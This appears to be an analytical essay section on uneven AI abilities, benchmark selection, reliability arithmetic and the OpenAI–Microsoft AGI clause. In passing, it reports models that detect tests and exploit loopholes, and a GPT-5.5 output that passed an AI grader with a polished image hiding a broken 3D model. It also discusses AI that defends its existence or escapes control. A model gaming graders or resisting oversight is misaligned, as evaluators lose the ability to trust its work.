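Most of these results fit the description of moving gaps best. Models have greatly improved at tasks they once failed, including some freelance projects and the ARC-AGI-3 games, while testers have found new weaknesses in everyday scenes and long projects. Judgment looks more like a parallel rise, because models are improving at it but are still worse at it than at coding and mathematics. The decline in Krakauer's general factor would be further evidence of persistent differences, but it comes almost entirely from very small groups of models.

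Gaps in AI abilities would appear to move even if they didn't, because people pay attention to tests that models fail and retire tests that models pass. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the testers keep only the 40 it failed. If the next model can do all 60 retired tasks and half of the remaining 40, it can do 80 of the original 100, but the published score falls from 60% to 50%. New tests therefore make the remaining weaknesses look larger than they are relative to everything a model can do.

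Other choices have the opposite effect. Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure AI where it will matter most. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a profile limited to high-impact fields will probably miss some weak areas.

Developers can also fix a well-known failure without improving the general ability behind it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes how models such as GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek R1 failed at a sliding puzzle and other simple tasks. The essay accepts that training on these tasks would easily solve them, but finds it concerning that all the models' other training had not. According to a summary on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), success by later models on the same examples would therefore be "zero evidence" of progress toward AGI. That claim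 is too strong, since a model might also succeed because it had become better at reasoning. Testing models on new examples of the same kind would help distinguish better reasoning from training on specific tasks.

There is also an evaluation gap between how models perform in tests and in real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers can miss dangerous abilities. Scores can also be too high because the grader makes mistakes. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human judges on older models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was badly malformed. A judge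 has to open the 3D model to discover this, and current AI systems are weak at operating the software needed to do so.

To measure whether profiles are becoming smoother, researchers would need to draw a broad sample of tasks without regard to what models can do, and keep it unchanged for years. The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close, because its projects are real commissions. The index could also show whether the projects that are hard for AI are increasingly the ones that are hard for people. If so, models should start to do worse on projects that take professionals longer, as they already do in coding. The Center for AI Safety had found no such pattern by the time it tested Fable 5, but thinks this may change as models improve.

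## Whether one weak ability matters, and whether anything happens at a threshold

If gaps in AI abilities shift but do not disappear, their practical effect depends on whether something else can fill them. For example, a lawyer with a poor memory can keep good notes, but a surgeon with shaking hands cannot compensate by learning more anatomy.

### When weaknesses multiply

Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a system gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors on different steps are independent, its chance of completing the job is:

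0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

If it gets one of the steps right only 50% of the time, the chance becomes:

0.99⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 46%

The system's average reliability has fallen only from 99% to about 94%, but its success rate has halved. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise the success rate to just 50%, while improving the weak step to 75% would raise it to 69%.

Economists call this kind of work an O-ring process. Michael Kremer introduced the idea in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such a process, improving the weakest step helps most. One more percentage point of reliability on the weak step adds about 0.9 points to the success rate, twice as much as a point on any other step.

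The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have applied the idea to automation. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among a job's tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. In a ten-hour day with ten tasks, for example, automating five leaves two hours for each of the rest. Partial automation can therefore raise the worker's pay, because the value of the machine's work depends on the tasks that remain. In that case, estimates based only on the share of a job's tasks that AI can do will overstate how many jobs it will eliminate. Ethan Mollick argued in late 2025 that a single bottleneck can keep a very capable model from changing a job much, and that fixing the bottleneck can make progress look sudden.

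### When strengths make up for weaknesses

A weak step does less harm if the system can tell when the step has failed and try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94% of the time, which raises the success rate for the whole job from 46% to 86%. If a person took over the step and got it right 99% of the time, the rate for the whole job would return to 90%.

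Trying again helps only if failure is partly a matter of chance. A model that cannot read a certain kind of chart will probably misread it every time. The system, or someone else, also has to notice the failure. A system's poor judgment of its own work therefore does more harm than most weaknesses, because it prevents the system from correcting its other errors. A poor sense of rhythm, for example, would do less harm in most jobs. Claude Fable 5.2 judged its own work poorly in Mollick's trials.

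How much reliability matters also depends on how much harm a failure does. A system that succeeds 46% of the time has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. That is enough for a mathematician who can check each proof by computer or a hacker who needs only one way into a network, but a system with that success rate would be useless for running a payroll.

People can therefore reach very different conclusions from the same profile. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice seems closely related to how capable they think AI is overall. The two don't have to go together, since a pessimist could judge AI by its best abilities and still argue that they will change little. It would make more sense to choose according to the task, using the best performance where one success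 is enough and the worst where any failure is unacceptable.

### Whether a workaround counts as an ability

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to cover for a weak one, create a brittle illusion of generality. Their main example is long-term memory, for which GPT-5 scored zero. Users can work around this weakness by putting a whole collection of documents or code into the model's context window, the text it can consider at once. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and will not work for tasks that accumulate information over days or weeks.

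The amount of rereading grows faster than the project. Suppose a project produces 50,000 words of notes a day, and the model rereads all of them every morning. By the end of 20 days, it will have reread 9.5 million words to keep track of a million. Doubling the project to 40 days would roughly quadruple the rereading.

Hendrycks and colleagues' other example is search tools, which they think hide two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no record of its own experiences that it can keep updating. A search can find the minutes of last week's meeting, but the model does not learn from the meeting just by retrieving them. As a possible remedy, the researchers suggest adding a component that continually adjusts the model's internal settings to take in new experience.

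They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, however good the other parts are. The ten-step job is limited in much the same way, but their total score is an average, so strong abilities can make up for a weak one.

Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, testing the model alone would not show how the product performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain is also made of different parts that work together. They admit it is awkward that a model would then become more intelligent when someone improved the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how large this effect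 can be.

The two approaches suit different purposes. A company choosing a product needs to know how well the complete system does the job, and has little reason to care which part stores customers' names. Someone predicting how the system will do on longer or less familiar work needs to know whether it relies on a workaround, which may fail when conditions change. Testers could find out by lengthening a task or removing tools until performance falls.

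Workarounds have already lasted longer than the 2025 paper suggested. Mollick's teams of Fable agents kept a project going for at least 12 days, with some help from him. That is still far from learning a job over several months, as a new employee does.

### Whether the consequences of AGI arrive together

People often expect AGI to bring several changes at once, including mass automation, rapid scientific progress and new dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues separate these by defining other important kinds of AI, some of which could arrive before AGI and some after it. The last column of this table gives what their definitions seem to imply:

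| Kind of AI | What it can do | How much of AGI's breadth it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Some |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure | Some |
| Self-sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence | Probably much of it |
| Recursive AI | Do all of AI research and development without people, leading to much more advanced AI | Probably much of it |
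| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all cognitive fields | Nearly all |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | Nearly all, plus physical skills |

These definitions only loosely limit the order in which these systems could appear. Superintelligence and replacement AI could hardly come long before AGI, but an AI system able to attack a power grid could, because such an attack does not require remembering last week's conversations or recognizing a melody. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from economic value, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions.

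Dangerous AI abilities have already advanced further than some ordinary ones. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but the model was still much worse than people at understanding everyday scenes.

#### Whether a low floor makes AI safer

Morris and colleagues describe how uneven abilities could make an AI system either more dangerous or safer. A system with outstanding scientific or coding skills but little awareness of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the powerful but uncomprehending servant of Jewish legend. But a very uneven system may be unable to carry out a long plan without people to fill its gaps, and those people would probably also supervise it more closely. Morris and colleagues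 therefore suggest, as a hypothesis for researchers to test, that such a system may be less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities.

A low floor protects less against people misusing AI than against AI acting alone, because people can fill the gaps. In the ten-step example, a system working alone succeeds 46% of the time, but a criminal who can do the weak step raises its success rate to 90%. Attackers can also often tolerate several failures.

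Morris and colleagues would treat improvement in a model's weakest abilities as an early warning. Planning a biological attack, for example, requires reasoning, technical skill and specialist knowledge together, so a model that is getting better at everything may be closer to a dangerous combination of abilities than we would expect from its best single score.

#### Where a sudden change is plausible

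Morris and colleagues also suggest that very uneven systems will mostly work alongside people, whose skills remain valuable wherever the AI is weak. In their view, a system with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than human workers, and then replace them quickly.

A sudden change could also come from closing the last gap in a particular kind of work. Suppose AI does nine hours of every ten-hour job instantly, and a person has to do the remaining hour. A firm with 100 workers can then produce as much as 1,000 workers used to. Making the AI better at its nine hours will not raise output further. But if AI takes over the tenth hour too, output is no longer limited by the number of workers, only by the firm's computing budget and customer demand.

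Each kind of work would reach this point at a different time, and none requires AGI to get there. For example, a system that cannot understand films may still be able to keep books without a human bookkeeper. The term "AGI" is therefore a poor guide to when such changes will happen, even if they are abrupt.

AI research is the most important example, because it could affect all the others. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that much of the delay in this research comes from writing and running code. A model that was excellent at programming but poor at original ideas could still speed up the research considerably. They also consider whether a sufficiently advanced system could improve its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses. In that case, an uneven system might produce AGI without being AGI itself, and the weakest abilities could improve very quickly.

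### Toner's case for studying the order of events

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argued in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that people pay too much attention to where AI is heading and too little to what happens on the way. She accepts that AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things, but she wants to know which abilities will come first, how far apart they will arrive, and how intensively people will be able to use each one.

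She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will predictably even out in the end, but turbulence can leave very hot and very cold patches for a long time. Similarly, the order in which new AI abilities arrive may determine who gains power, who loses a job and who can respond, and these people will influence what developers build next.

Toner gives several reasons to expect unevenness to last. One is that computers can check some kinds of work much more easily than others. Another is that much of what a worker needs to know is hard to put into a context window. For example, the colleague who manages her center's finances has to deal with awkward university websites and partly outdated instructions, and know whom to call when something doesn't work. Some settings also include opponents who want the AI to fail, so an army can't use a model that is easy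 to trick, even if a group of scientists can. Finally, physical experience matters even in work that seems purely intellectual. Toner doubts that an AI system could easily replace a senior chemist who gives advice over video, because the advice draws on decades of building and repairing equipment by hand.

Context and opponents depend on the workplace rather than the model, so a system could score above the human median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties and still be much more useful in some jobs than in others. Even if AI crossed a clear threshold on one day, its effects would take longer to appear.

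Toner acknowledges two common arguments against her view. Once AI can do everything a remote employee does, companies may be able to use it without reorganizing their work. And once AI can automate its own research, it may be able to fix its remaining weaknesses. She says these arguments might be right, but asks whether the world will already have changed radically by then. Some of her examples are dated. In 2025, a Gemini model trying to sell merchandise could not click a button properly and blamed the website, but leading models now score well on much harder tests of computer use. Her main argument still holds, because it requires only that the gaps in AI's abilities last long enough for people to act in the meantime.

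Toner argues that if AI abilities improve unevenly, it makes sense to work now on using AI to defend against cyberattacks and pandemics, so that AI is good at these tasks when the dangers arrive. If all abilities improved together, people working on these defenses could wait for better models. She expects teams of people and AI systems to remain important for quite a long time, and she finds it more productive to ask how "crazy" things will get, and how soon, than to argue about a date for AGI.

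### The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this rule to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

The broad definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is hard to apply in a contract. According to a 2024 report that Willison quotes, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This is easier to measure, but profit also depends on prices, costs and competition. A company could reach the figure with a narrow product, or miss it with a generally intelligent one that faced cheap rivals.

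The companies also had to agree on who would decide. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so too early, as Fortune (2025) explained. OpenAI could gain from an early declaration because it might end or change Microsoft's rights. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 therefore required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. OpenAI's announcement gave no definition for the panel to use. These were the main terms:

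| | Under the October 2025 agreement | Under the April 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

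The companies had already made the clause less important by October 2025, when they had agreed that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products even after AGI. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist instead set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and planned to define what that meant when the time came.

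In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later, they replaced the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and did not mention AGI. Willison concluded from this wording that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this. Greg Brockman confirmed it at the September briefing that Siegler quotes.

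The companies tried a broad definition, a profit target and a panel of experts, and finally settled on dates and a limit on payments. This is good evidence that AGI was an awkward trigger for a contract, but weaker evidence that nobody could define AGI well enough, because both companies also wanted more freedom to work with others and more certainty about their income. The change affects how much one can learn from OpenAI's public claims. Before April 2026, a formal declaration of AGI could have started a costly dispute with Microsoft. That risk was gone when Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" four months later.

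### Choosing between one threshold, several thresholds and a vague region

Someone who needs to act on AI progress can set a single threshold for AGI, set separate thresholds for particular abilities, or treat AGI as a region with vague edges. Each is useful for different things:

| | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Forecasts, prizes and other questions that need a yes or no | Tiny differences can decide the result |
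| Separate thresholds | Safety rules and decisions about particular jobs | They can miss dangerous combinations of abilities |
| Region with vague edges | Describing a period or a general trend | It cannot trigger a decision |

A single threshold lets people check predictions against results, such as Adam Khoja's forecast about scores on the ten-ability definition. But a system just above the threshold may be almost identical to one just below it, and anyone with money at stake has a reason to dispute the tests. Few consequences should therefore depend on crossing the threshold, unless a neutral judge can apply a fixed definition.

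Separate thresholds are better for preventing harm because each can trigger a specific response. If a model becomes dangerously good at cyberattacks, its developer can restrict who uses it for that purpose, whatever its score for memory or vision. Morris and colleagues point out that AI companies already monitor particular abilities for critical levels under their safety frameworks. But suppose a company sets a threshold of 80 for both biology and planning. A model that scores 79 on both would trigger no safeguards, while one that scores 81 and 20 would, even though the first may be more dangerous. Tracking a model's lowest score as well as its strongest abilities, as Morris and colleagues propose, would help identify such cases.

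Treating AGI as a region with vague edges fits how people use many other words. Historians write about the Industrial Revolution without agreeing on exactly when it began, and they may one day write about AGI the same way. But a vague boundary doesn't much help a regulator or company decide what to do about a borderline system.
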